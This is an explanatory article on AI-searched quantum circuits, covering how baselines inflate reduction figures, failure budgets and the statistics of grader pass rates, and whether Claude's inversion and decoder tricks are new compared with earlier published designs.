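Sharma and Lau's own circuit, which they describe in detail, is one way to save this much. It divides the inputs into 222 pieces of 512 to 32,768 values each and uses a quadratic on each piece.

For a rough example, suppose X = 100,000 and one piece runs from 99,328 to 100,351, with its center at 99,840, so X is 160 above the center. The coefficients below come from the function's value and derivatives at the center and differ slightly from the circuit's own.

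| Part of the quadratic | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Angle at the center | 0.33440282 | 0.33440282 |
| Slope × 160 | −0.00055681 | 0.33384601 |
| Curvature term × 160² | 0.00000095 | 0.33384695 |

The exact angle is also 0.33384695 to eight decimal places. Without the last row, the error would be more than nine times the tolerance.

The circuit multiplies only by the position within a piece. It also uses Booth's method from 1951, which handles two bits of the multiplier at a time. To multiply by 27, or 11011 in binary, the schoolbook method needs five controlled additions, one for each bit. Booth's method rewrites 27 as 2 × 16 − 4 − 1, which takes three additions or subtractions. The HHL circuit performs seven such additions or subtractions directly on the angle register, so it needs no separate register for the product.

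The circuit also uses nearly all the error it is allowed. Sharma and Lau checked all 2,031,616 inputs and found a maximum error of 0.97 ten-millionths of a radian, against a limit of 1. A more accurate circuit would score no better on this task and might need more gates.

### How much depends on the baseline

Every major part of Sharma and Lau's HHL circuit has a published precedent, including the piecewise quadratics, Booth's method and the clearing of table lookups by measurement. The search also had human help, since the researchers' instructions for the best circuit included handwritten hints. But the result shows that a 31-fold gain over the 2018 design doesn't require new algebra. Some of that gain may reflect the baseline's age, because Gidney didn't describe the measurement method for clearing lookups until 2019.

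The two newer circuits are much closer to each other than to the baseline. Sharma and Lau's circuit uses 22% fewer Toffolis and 10% more qubits than the Mythos 5 circuit, so the product of its Toffoli and qubit counts is 14% lower. If their circuit had been the baseline, the Mythos 5 circuit would have counted as a trade-off, with fewer qubits but more Toffolis.

Another circuit, which prices a target accrual redemption forward, shows how strongly the baseline can affect a headline figure. This contract can make a payment on each of 26 dates until the total reaches a cap. One reference circuit computes the market price on every date, which involves an exponential. A second looks up the payment directly from a running sum of market movements.

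| Circuit | Toffolis | Qubits | Cost product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes each price | 3,334,652 | 653 | 2.18 billion |
| Looks up each payment | 28,428 | 384 | 10.9 million |
| Found by the search | 8,381 | 269 | 2.25 million |

The final circuit is 966 times better than the first reference and 4.84 times better than the second. Sharma and Lau use the second comparison as their headline result and say the switch to lookups accounts for the 200-fold difference between the references.

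The 4.84-fold saving involves some algebra. Payments on later dates are worth slightly less today, so the contract's value is a discounted total. The circuit also needs the undiscounted total to determine when the payments reach the cap. Storing two wide totals would waste qubits, so the circuit stores the undiscounted total and a small correction, which is the difference between the two. Suppose the cap is 5, the first two payments would be 3 and 4, and the discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98. The undiscounted total is 7, the correction is −0.01 × 3 − 0.02 × 4 = −0.11, and the excess over the cap is 2. The value is 7 − 0.11 − 0.98 × 2 = 4.93. The cap reduces the second payment to 2, so the direct calculation, 0.99 × 3 + 0.98 × 2, also gives 4.93.

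Sharma and Lau didn't measure the effect of this identity separately. The final circuit also uses smaller tables and narrower registers, so the identity accounts for only part of the 4.84.

### DeepMind's arcsine circuit

In November 2026, Kohli and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini 4 agents and formal proofs to report a 290-fold reduction for a similar function, arcsin(y). They multiply the number of qubits by the number of T gates rather than Toffoli gates. They count each Toffoli in the baseline as four T gates, so dividing the T counts by four gives a rough comparison with the HHL angle circuit.

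| | HHL angle (Mythos 5) | Arcsine (DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|
| Argument of the arcsine | 1/64 to 1/2 | −1 to 1 |
| Allowed error, in ten-millionths of a radian | 1 | 1.25 |
| Baseline | 14,922 Toffolis, 323 qubits | About 110,000 Toffolis, 245 qubits |
| New circuit | 1,348 Toffolis, 115 qubits | About 925 Toffolis, 100 qubits |
| Reduction | 31-fold | 290-fold |

DeepMind's improvement factor is about nine times larger, but its circuit's cost product is only about 1.7 times lower. Most of the difference comes from the baselines, since DeepMind's baseline has a cost product 5.6 times higher. Counting four T gates per Toffoli on both sides would leave the ratio the same, so the change of unit doesn't explain the difference.

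The tasks also differ. The HHL circuit has to deal with the division in C/X, while DeepMind's has to cover arguments close to 1, where the arcsine curve becomes very steep and polynomials approximate it poorly. An identity helps there:

arcsin(y) = π/2 − 2 arcsin(√((1 − y)/2))

For y = 0.98, the square root is 0.1, and the arcsine of 0.1 is about 0.10017. The right-hand side is then 1.57080 − 0.20033 = 1.37046, which is the arcsine of 0.98. *A Constraint-Preserving Preconditioned Quantum Solver* uses an equivalent identity for the arccosine. Both identities require a square root. DeepMind's baseline computes one by Newton iteration, which helps explain why it takes so many more gates than the HHL baseline.

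That baseline is also accurate only to about one part in a million, roughly eight times less precise than the new circuit. Matching the new circuit's precision would probably have required more gates, so the 290-fold figure may understate the gain over that method.

DeepMind's agents made most of the improvement using only circuits that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, the same kind that Gu and colleagues used. Under this restriction, they reached 4,152 T gates and 100 qubits, a 260-fold reduction. Kohli and colleagues then lifted the restriction and relied on formal proof instead. The agents found a way to look up the coefficients with 33% fewer gates, which lowered the total by a further 11%.

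For a molecular simulation in the same paper, the agents avoided evaluating a polynomial directly. The circuit needs 1/r, where r is the distance between two particles, and it can calculate r² with few gates. Within each interval of r², it picks one of four precomputed numbers at random, with probabilities that depend on r², so that the average is close to 1/r.

A simple version for r² between 1 and 2 could use the numbers 1, 0.833, 0.766 and 0.707. At r² = 1.5, their probabilities are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so the average is 0.813, while the true value of 1/r is 0.816. This suits a simulation that uses 1/r only as an average interaction strength, but it wouldn't work for the HHL task, which requires an accurate angle for every input.

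### The other four tasks

Both counts also fell in the remaining four tasks, but the reported gains are smaller. Gu and colleagues list table lookup in their introduction among the basic routines that many quantum algorithms rely on, so improvements to these small circuits could carry over to larger ones.

Researchers could use the published code to test how much of Claude's advantage comes from new designs rather than old baselines. They could update each baseline with current methods for addition, multiplication and lookup, then run it through the same evaluator.

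## Leaving out circuitry for rare inputs

Even tasks with exact answers, such as inversion and decoding, can have a *failure budget*, the share of inputs on which the circuit may go wrong. A quantum circuit includes every branch in every run, so a designer with a failure budget can save resources by leaving out circuitry that only rare inputs need, as Gu and colleagues explain.

### Why the last few inputs take so many gates

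Schrottenloher's point-addition circuit shows where the saving comes from. It runs a version of Euclid's algorithm on two 256-bit numbers. Each round removes at least one of their 512 bits, so no input needs more than about 512 rounds. Most need far fewer. In Schrottenloher's experiments, the number of rounds followed a bell curve with an average of about 362 and a standard deviation of about 10. The circuit stops four standard deviations above the average, at about 400 rounds. If the bell curve holds that far out, the choice looks like this:

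| Rounds in the circuit | Share of inputs that need more |
|---|---|
| 362 | 1 in 2 |
| 391 | 1 in 740 |
| 400 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 410 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 512 | None |

Stopping after 400 rounds instead of 512 removes 22% of them. The exact failure rate allowed matters much less, since ten more rounds would make failures about 100 times rarer.

The same circuit compares only the top 40 to 50 bits of long numbers. Two random numbers have the same top 40 bits about once in a trillion comparisons, so this shortcut rarely causes an error. Khattar and colleagues mention other shortcuts, such as dropping low-order carry bits and shortening intermediate registers.

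### Stopping after 533 steps

590 steps are enough for every input, but Claude's inversion circuit runs only 533. In the documentation that 林 describes, the rare inputs that need more than 533 steps count toward the failure budget.

This works only because the prime is large. With p = 7, a circuit that stopped after five steps, one step early, would fail on the inputs 5 and 6, a third of the total.

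Running all 590 steps would raise the Toffoli count by roughly 11%, from 4.0 million to 4.4 million. If the record of past steps also needed one more qubit for each of the 57 extra steps, the qubit count would rise from 935 to 992.

### One spare slot in the decoder

In the decoder, allowing rare failures saves qubits instead of steps. Some inputs produce exceptional intermediate values that the circuit has to store. To handle every input, it would need room for the largest possible number of these values. Antipov reports that Claude's 403 million simulations showed that room for one is almost always enough. The circuit therefore reserves 19 qubits instead of hundreds, and about one run in 10,000 fails because it needs more room.

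A rough estimate shows why one slot is sensible. Suppose the exceptions are the unexpected zero discrepancies in Berlekamp–Massey, which can occur at 35 points per run, with a 1 in 4,096 chance at each.

| Slots for exceptional values | Share of runs that need more |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 120 |
| 1 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million |
| 35 | None |

The first slot makes failures about 240 times rarer. A second slot would use more qubits to prevent failures that the task already tolerates. The estimated failure rate with one slot is about a third of the reported rate, which is fairly close for a simple calculation. The 19 qubits would be enough to hold a 12-bit field element and a 7-bit label for one of the 70 steps, although Antipov doesn't explain the number.

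If all 403 million simulations tested this one setting, about 40,000 would have failed, enough to measure the failure rate to within about 1%. The test inputs also have to match those in the algorithm. Khattar and colleagues report that the main DQI example has about 31 errors on average and reaches the maximum of 35 only 2.8% of the time. A test that always used 35 errors could give a misleading failure rate.

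### What 20 failures in 100,000 can show

The grader for point addition tests far fewer inputs. According to 林, it samples 100,000 and passes a circuit that fails on at most 20 of them, or 0.02%. A circuit's chance of passing depends on its true failure rate.

| True failure rate | Expected failures | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 99.8% |
| 0.015% | 15 | 92% |
| 0.02% | 20 | 56% |
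| 0.025% | 25 | 19% |
| 0.03% | 30 | 3.5% |

A pass is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below about 0.03%, but weaker evidence that it is below 0.02%.

Failing less often than the limit does not improve the cost product, so a search will tend to favor circuits that fail nearly as often as the limit allows. A search also makes many attempts. If it tried 28 variants that each had a true failure rate of 0.03%, and tested each on fresh inputs, there would be a 63% chance that at least one passed. A larger test of the final circuit would distinguish a failure rate of 0.02% from one of 0.03%. On 10 million new inputs, the lower rate would give about 2,000 failures and the higher rate about 3,000, a difference far too large to be luck.

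Google's contest has stronger safeguards against lucky passes. Its test inputs depend on the circuit file, so a contestant could keep adding gates that do nothing until an easy set of inputs came up. To prevent this, the verifier mixes a secret value into the calculation that selects the inputs. It also allows a false-pass probability of only 1 in 2¹²⁸. At that confidence level, 20 failures in 100,000 tests would show only that the true failure rate is below about 0.15%, and zero failures would show only that it is below 0.09%.

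### How failures add up

Shor's algorithm for secp256k1 performs 28 point additions. If each fails on 0.02% of inputs, at most about 0.56% of the superposition goes wrong. Khattar and colleagues' bound then puts the final state within a distance of 0.15 of the correct one, so the chance of success falls by at most 15 percentage points. Schrottenloher puts the chance of success at more than 50% for a single run. An ordinary computer can easily check the answer, so the algorithm can be run again if it fails.

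DQI also tolerates occasional decoder failures. It calls the decoder once per run, and an ordinary computer checks every polynomial it produces, so a decoding failure can waste a run but can't cause a bad polynomial to be accepted. Khattar and colleagues calculate that a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 increases the number of runs by at most 6%, while a rate of 1 in 100 could nearly double it. Saving 200 qubits on a circuit as large as Google's 1,893-qubit reference decoder would lower the cost product by more than 10%, which outweighs a 6% increase in runs.

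A simulation of electrons is much less tolerant of failures. Google's benchmark for the function 1/√x models 218 electrons, and the simulation evaluates the function for all 23,653 pairs of electrons in each time step. A circuit with a failure rate of 0.02% would fail about five times per time step. The benchmark allows no failures, and its verifier runs each of the 3,133,452 possible inputs 64 times.

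### Were the baselines allowed to fail?

The circuit by Luo and colleagues, the baseline for the 17-fold reduction, had no failure budget. An earlier design by Proos and Zalka left out rare inputs that didn't fit into its registers. It also relied on a limit of 4.5n steps, or 1,152 for 256 bits. Luo and colleagues call that limit inaccurate and prove a limit of 1,620 steps instead.

Claude's circuit would keep most of its advantage if it had to be correct on every input. With 590 steps and 992 qubits, the reduction in Toffolis would go from about 17-fold to 16-fold, and the reduction in the cost product from 15-fold to 13-fold. The loss would be larger if Claude's circuit also uses the failure budget in other ways, such as narrower registers. But Luo and colleagues could probably shorten their circuit too with the same budget.

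Schrottenloher's circuits, like Claude's, are allowed to fail on a small fraction of inputs. Schrottenloher puts their failure rate at about 1 in 10,000 at most, because the circuits succeeded on 10,000 random inputs. But a circuit with exactly that failure rate would pass such a test 37% of the time. With 95% confidence, the test rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000.

Requiring circuits to be correct on every input could change how other designs rank. Long and colleagues built unoptimized division and multiplication circuits from both divsteps and ping-pong, and tested them on the same 128 cases, including some that need unusually many rounds.

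| Method | Rounds | Qubits | Toffolis | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divsteps | 741 | 3,300 | 7.5 million | 0 |
| Ping-pong | 768 | 2,320 | 6.3 million | 12 |
| Ping-pong | 1,536 | 3,088 | 12.6 million | 0 |

Ping-pong uses 16% fewer Toffolis if it is allowed to fail on the hard cases, but 68% more if it must handle them. Even 1,536 rounds of ping-pong have not been proven to be enough for every input, whereas 741 rounds have been proven enough for this version of divsteps.

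Increasing the optimized ping-pong circuit for secp256k1 from 704 rounds to 1,536 would add 832 qubits to the log and roughly double the Toffolis. The product of qubits and Toffolis would rise from about 1.3 billion to about 4.5 billion, while Claude's 590-step circuit would come to about 4.4 billion. This rough projection suggests that much of ping-pong's lead depends on being allowed to fail on rare inputs.

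An exact version of Claude's decoder would probably keep the 12-fold saving in Toffolis, because that saving comes mainly from the algorithm, while the 19-qubit reserve affects memory. The reduction in qubits is less certain. Google doesn't mention leaving out rare inputs in its description of its Euclid-based decoder, and an exact version of Claude's would need hundreds more qubits. That could push it above the baseline, so the decoder would no longer be a task in which both counts fell. Antipov doesn't give the decoder's total qubit count, so the margin is unclear.

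### Failures too rare to sample

Random tests work well for failure rates near 0.02%, but they can't measure much rarer failures. Even 403 million simulations would have a 96% chance of missing an event that happens once in 10 billion runs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to deal with failures that rare in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, where they used GPT-6 Astra to redesign a circuit for factoring 2,048-bit numbers. The circuit does arithmetic modulo about 20,000 primes. In their main design, it adds 192 numbers smaller than p for each prime p. The total averages about 96p and could be almost twice that. To save qubits, the circuit stores the total in a 26-bit register that covers only values within about 32p of the average, so anything further away overflows. The circuit holds up to 24 totals at once, so 32-bit registers like those in an earlier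 design would take up to 144 more qubits.

Suppose 100,000 random tests for each prime found no overflow. The overflow rate for each prime would then be below 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. Across 20,000 primes, a rate near that limit would still average about 0.6 overflows per run, so the tests couldn't show that the circuit is usable.

Li and colleagues calculated a limit instead. If S is the total, μ its average and H the distance to overflow, then for any positive number t:

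P(S − μ ≥ H) ≤ e^(−tH) × E[e^(t(S − μ))]

The left side is the probability of an overflow at the top, and E means the average over all inputs. The 192 numbers are independent, so the average on the right is a product of 192 smaller averages. Each smaller average covers a table of at most 256 entries, all of which an ordinary computer can go through. A similar calculation handles totals that are too low.

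A simpler formula, Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the range of each number. It is strong enough for 27-bit registers, but for 26 bits it limits the overflow probability only to about 1 in 21,000 per prime, which is too weak for 20,000 primes. Hoeffding's inequality also covers numbers that are always at one end of their range or the other. The actual numbers are spread almost evenly and have about a third of that variance, so an overflow requires a total about eight standard deviations from the average. Using the table entries themselves, Li and colleagues show that overflows move the final state by a distance of at most 0.000034. They also prove that an overflow still leaves the temporary qubits clean and the signs correct.

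The calculation depends on the total being a sum of independent numbers. The number of divsteps an input needs doesn't have such a simple form, so the same method wouldn't directly give the share of inputs that need more than 533. With a budget of 0.02%, though, a large enough random sample can measure that share.

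## Whether circuit designers saw the tricks as new

Claude's tricks could be new because Claude found an identity nobody had written down, or because it made a known algorithm work where nobody had managed to before. Claude might also have rediscovered a trick that other designers already used. Any of these can produce a better circuit, so gate counts alone don't show which happened.

Even a known method can need a lot of work before it suits a quantum circuit. Google's reference circuit for 1/√x starts from a rough guess and improves it with a single Newton step, a method that Khattar and colleagues trace to the code of the video game *Quake III Arena*. The game uses floating-point numbers, but the circuit designers had to switch to fixed-point numbers, get the first guess from a cubic polynomial, and clear every intermediate value.

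### What Gu and colleagues claim

In their abstract, Gu and colleagues describe "a new reversible architecture for prime-field modular inversion" and call divsteps "previously impractical for reversible integer arithmetic." They don't claim to have invented divsteps, and the abstract doesn't call their circuit the first reversible version. For the other seven tasks, the abstract claims lower counts but no new mathematics. Antipov attributes to them the broader claim that Claude found new ways to structure calculations and didn't just improve existing designs.

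The words "prime-field" and "integer" exclude some earlier work. Bernstein and Yang's 2019 paper covers polynomials as well as whole numbers, and in 2025 Khattar, Shutty and colleagues designed a reversible circuit for the polynomial version as part of their work on decoding. Polynomials are easier because adding them involves no carries. The limit on the combined length of f and g falls by one at every step, so polynomials of degree up to 256 need at most 511 steps. Whole numbers don't follow this pattern because of carries and signs, and the 2019 paper's limit for 256-bit numbers is 741 steps.

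A method described as impractical may also have been tried already. Any algorithm with a fixed number of steps can run reversibly if the circuit has room for a full record. Long and colleagues built an unoptimized divsteps circuit for whole numbers to compare it with their ping-pong method, and it needed 3,300 qubits just for a division and a multiplication. Khattar and colleagues cite Long's paper in their own, which is dated October 22, 2026, a week after Gu and colleagues released theirs. It is therefore unclear which of the two divsteps circuits appeared first, and Claude's may not be the first reversible one for whole numbers. Calling it the first compact one is easier to defend, since it performs a whole point addition with 935 qubits.

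Claims to be first often depend on their qualifiers. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) claim the first Lean development with a machine-checked theorem about recovering a private key on P-256, a standard elliptic curve, that includes both a success probability and resource counts. These qualifiers matter because other teams had already used proof software to verify large parts of Shor's factoring algorithm, in one case everything from the reversible multiplier to the recovered factors.

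Lean checks that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but it doesn't search the literature, so a Lean proof can't show whether a result is new. In Zhang and colleagues' project, people compared the formal statements with the published papers they were based on.

At least one result in Claude's Lean proof was already known. The developers of libsecp256k1, a library that Bitcoin software uses for elliptic-curve arithmetic, have relied since 2021 on the fact that 590 steps are always enough. The theorems about branch recovery are more likely to be new, because few people had a reason to look for them before. An ordinary program can overwrite its old values and never has to run divsteps backward.

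### Kaliski's parity rule

The idea of working out a past branch from the numbers still in memory is older than Claude's circuit. Reversible versions of Kaliski's inversion algorithm already did this for one of the two bits that describe each round.

Kaliski's algorithm uses two numbers, A and B, which start as p and x, and two coefficients, r and s, which start as 0 and 1. The rules for a round are:

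| Situation | Change to the numbers | Change to the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| A is even | Halve A | Double s |
| A is odd and B is even | Halve B | Double r |
| Both are odd and A is larger | Replace A with (A − B)/2 | Add s to r, then double s |
| Both are odd and A is not larger | Replace B with (B − A)/2 | Add r to s, then double r |

With p = 7 and x = 3, the calculation takes four rounds.

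| Round | Operation | A | B | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Subtract B from A and halve | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Halve A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Subtract A from B and halve | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | Subtract A from B and halve | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

After the rounds that changed A, r is odd. After the rounds that changed B, r is even. This always holds, because of the identity

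As + Br = p

Every round preserves it. A round that changes A doubles s, so As is even, and r must be odd because p is odd. A round that changes B doubles r, so r is even.

A circuit can therefore use the lowest bit of r to clear the flag that shows which number the round changed. The circuit still has to store a bit for whether the round subtracted, because the parity of r doesn't determine this. Rounds 1 and 2 both end with r = 1, but only round 1 subtracts. For a 256-bit prime and 512 rounds, the parity rule shortens the record from 1,024 bits to 512.

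### How Claude's relations differ

The swap test for divsteps, an elementary property and not one of Claude's results, works almost the same way. It uses a low bit of a coefficient to clear the swap flag and leaves the odd flag in the record. A circuit using only this test would store one bit for each of its 533 steps, slightly more than a Kaliski circuit does. If Claude's relations did no more than that, they would be Kaliski's rule applied to a different algorithm.

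The qubit count suggests that Claude's rules do more than test parity. Claude's circuit uses at least 110 fewer qubits than a divsteps circuit with a full 533-bit record would need, so it probably recovers some of the bits that a simple parity test would leave in the record. Antipov's account also suggests this, because Claude's early rules worked only on small examples, whereas a parity rule holds at every size and can be proved in a few lines.

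The coefficients also differ in size. In Kaliski's algorithm, none of the four numbers is ever negative. As long as A and B are both at least 1, the identity keeps r and s from exceeding p, so a circuit can store them as exact whole numbers in registers of ordinary length and read their parity directly.

Divsteps has a similar identity, fv − gu = p, but its numbers can be negative, so large terms can cancel. With p = 7 and input 1, the values after four steps are f = −1, g = −1, u = 12 and v = 5. The identity gives −5 + 12 = 7, although u is already larger than p. The swap test needs exact coefficients, which take extra space here, so adapting Kaliski's rule to divsteps takes more than renaming the variables.

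Both designs recover some information and store the rest. A Kaliski circuit with the parity rule stores one bit in every round, whereas Claude's circuit stores only the branches that are hard to recover. 林 considers the new idea to be making divsteps reversible, which fits the abstract's description of an architecture. Finding out whether the underlying relations themselves had appeared before would require comparing the statements in the public Lean files with earlier work on divsteps and on reversible inversion.

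### Precedents for the decoder

The classical ideas behind the decoder are much older. Elwyn Berlekamp published his decoding algorithm in 1968. A year later, James Massey showed that it finds the shortest recurrence that generates a given sequence, which is what the decoder uses it for. In 1975, Yasuo Sugiyama and colleagues used Euclid's algorithm to decode the same family of codes, and in 1987 Jean-Louis Dornstetter showed that the two methods are equivalent.

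The earlier example with errors at positions 1 and 3 shows how close the two algorithms are. Modulo 7, Euclid's algorithm gives the quotient 5z² + 5z + 4. Multiplying by 2 makes the constant term 1 and gives 3z² + 3z + 1. Berlekamp–Massey ends with 1 − 4z + 3z², which is the same polynomial because −4 and 3 are equal modulo 7.

Claude therefore replaced one textbook method, Euclid's algorithm, with another, Berlekamp–Massey. *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* had already proposed Berlekamp–Massey for this quantum task in 2024 and included a reversible version. Tanuj Khattar and Ryan Babbush, who co-wrote that paper, also worked on Google's 2026 reference decoder, which still uses Euclid's algorithm.

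The part of Claude's work here that is most likely to be new is the circuit's method for clearing the intermediate values that Berlekamp–Massey leaves behind. A specialist could use the public code to compare this method with the 2024 design.

Some of the saving may not need a new idea. Khattar and colleagues write that every part of their reference decoder can be improved. For example, it performs a field inversion at each of the 4,095 positions, using 351 Toffolis each time, or about 1.44 million in all, which is a quarter of the circuit's total. A known way of avoiding some of those inversions would lower the count.

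### What specialists have said

The clearest reaction comes from the paper by Khattar and colleagues, who include two other prominent designers in this field, Craig Gidney and Babbush. They write in their acknowledgments that the paper by Gu and colleagues appeared while they were finishing their own. They note "significant overlap" between the two studies but say they worked independently.

Khattar and colleagues write that Gu and colleagues also build on the kickmix model, which Google introduced in March 2026 for its work on elliptic curves. Both teams studied Reed–Solomon decoding, electrical repulsion between charged particles, and lookup tables for simulating molecules. According to the acknowledgments, Babbush had spoken about speeding up these calculations two weeks earlier, in a recorded talk at a conference on AI and quantum research.

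Khattar and colleagues call the results from Gu and colleagues "strong" and say they show the value of combining fast classical checks with AI-driven search. They add that their own unpublished circuits improve on everything reported so far for their three benchmarks. The praise is somewhat more credible because it comes from a team at a rival company, but Google was also promoting a contest on those benchmarks, with $150,000 in prizes, and Khattar and colleagues cite the results in their acknowledgments as evidence that the contest is worthwhile.

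None of this is a judgment on whether Claude's tricks are new. "Strong results" could describe a new identity or a skillful combination of old ones. Google's three benchmarks don't include modular inversion, the task for which Gu and colleagues claim a new architecture, so the statement that all three can be improved doesn't apply to it.

Other obvious judges of whether Claude's branch recovery is original include Daniel Bernstein, who helped invent divsteps, and André Schrottenloher, who designed two of the competing point-addition circuits and is also an author of *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*. Neither seems to have published an opinion as of early December 2026, about seven weeks after the paper came out. The articles by Antipov and 林 quote no outside specialists, and Anthropic's post describes work by its own staff and collaborators, so there still seems to be no independent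 assessment of the novelty claim.

### Citation and reuse

Li and colleagues, who redesigned a circuit for factoring 2,048-bit numbers, cite the work and adopt the binary file format that Gu and colleagues developed for storing circuits as lists of gates. This shows that another team found the software useful, but it is not evidence about the identities, because a file format can be convenient whatever circuits it stores.

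In their introduction, Li and colleagues write that searches guided by language models have found "new mathematical constructions" and "compact quantum circuits," and they cite Gu and colleagues only for the circuits. They say the work shows that automated search can improve individual routines, including inversion and decoding. A sentence of background that doesn't review the algebra is weak evidence, but it doesn't support a claim that other designers have recognized Claude's identities as new.

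Li and colleagues are more specific about the origins of their own circuit. One part divides numbers by p − 1 for thousands of primes p. It uses a quantum version of non-restoring division, which they credit to earlier work, and a shortcut of their own. Restoring division subtracts the divisor at each step and adds it back if the result is negative, which takes two additions or subtractions. Non-restoring division leaves the negative result and corrects for it in the next step, so each step needs only one.

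The shortcut works because p − 1 is even and often divisible by a larger power of 2. For p = 13, the divisor is 12, or 4 × 3. Subtracting multiples of 12 never changes the last two bits of a number, so the circuit can ignore them during the division. To divide 29, which is 11101 in binary, it sets aside the final 01 and divides the remaining 111, or 7, by 3. The remainder is 1, and putting 01 back after it gives 101, or 5, which is the remainder of 29 divided by 12.

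Together, the two changes cut this part of the calculation from 504 Toffolis per prime to an average of 238. The fact about remainders is elementary, and non-restoring division is an old method, but the combination saves 5.29 million Toffolis per run. A similar breakdown for Claude's inversion circuit would show which relations came from earlier work and which Claude derived.

Kohli and colleagues at Google DeepMind released their own study of AI-designed quantum programs on November 6. They report in the abstract improvements of up to 1.4-fold over earlier baselines for parallel search and 2.5- to 11-fold for three scientific simulations. The abstract describes the programs as novel but doesn't mention Claude or discuss where its methods came from. The project's formal proofs check correctness and resource counts, so they don't establish originality either.

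### First published and first found

Anthropic compares Claude's designs with "the best published circuits," but designers in this field sometimes keep their best work secret. In March 2026, Google withheld its elliptic-curve circuits to avoid helping attackers. Instead, it released its testing software and a cryptographic proof that the hidden circuits had passed the tests. Anyone who later published the same design would be the first to publish it, even though Google had already found it.

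A case from June 2026 reportedly followed this pattern. Schrottenloher published an optimization that Gidney said he had already known about and held back for a year. Schrottenloher gets credit for making it public, which let other designers start using it. A literature search in May would not have shown that anyone already knew the trick.

The same could be true of Claude's relations. Even a thorough search that found no earlier example would show only that Claude's were the first in print. Being first in print is still a useful standard, because outsiders can check it and a secret method doesn't help anyone else build a better circuit.

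In Google's October paper, Khattar and colleagues published a hash of their best internal circuit for each benchmark. They plan to release the circuits when the contest ends, and anyone will then be able to confirm that Google had those exact files when it published the hashes.

The paper is dated one week after the release by Gu and colleagues, so the hashes can't show which circuits Google had before then or fully settle who was first. They also don't reveal how the circuits work, but once Google releases the files, designers could see whether its best decoder also uses Berlekamp–Massey and clears the intermediate values in a similar way. If it does, that would suggest that several teams could have found the idea.

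Independent discovery is becoming more likely as more people search the same problems with similar tools. Khattar and colleagues report that Google's release in March led to the ECDSA.Fail contest, in which more than 100 participants used AI coding agents to cut Toffoli counts by roughly half. Most of them had no background in quantum computing. In factoring, Li and colleagues reduced the work by sharing each table lookup among as many as 24 primes. They acknowledge that Sharma and Lau explored the same idea at the same time, with groups of up to eight primes.
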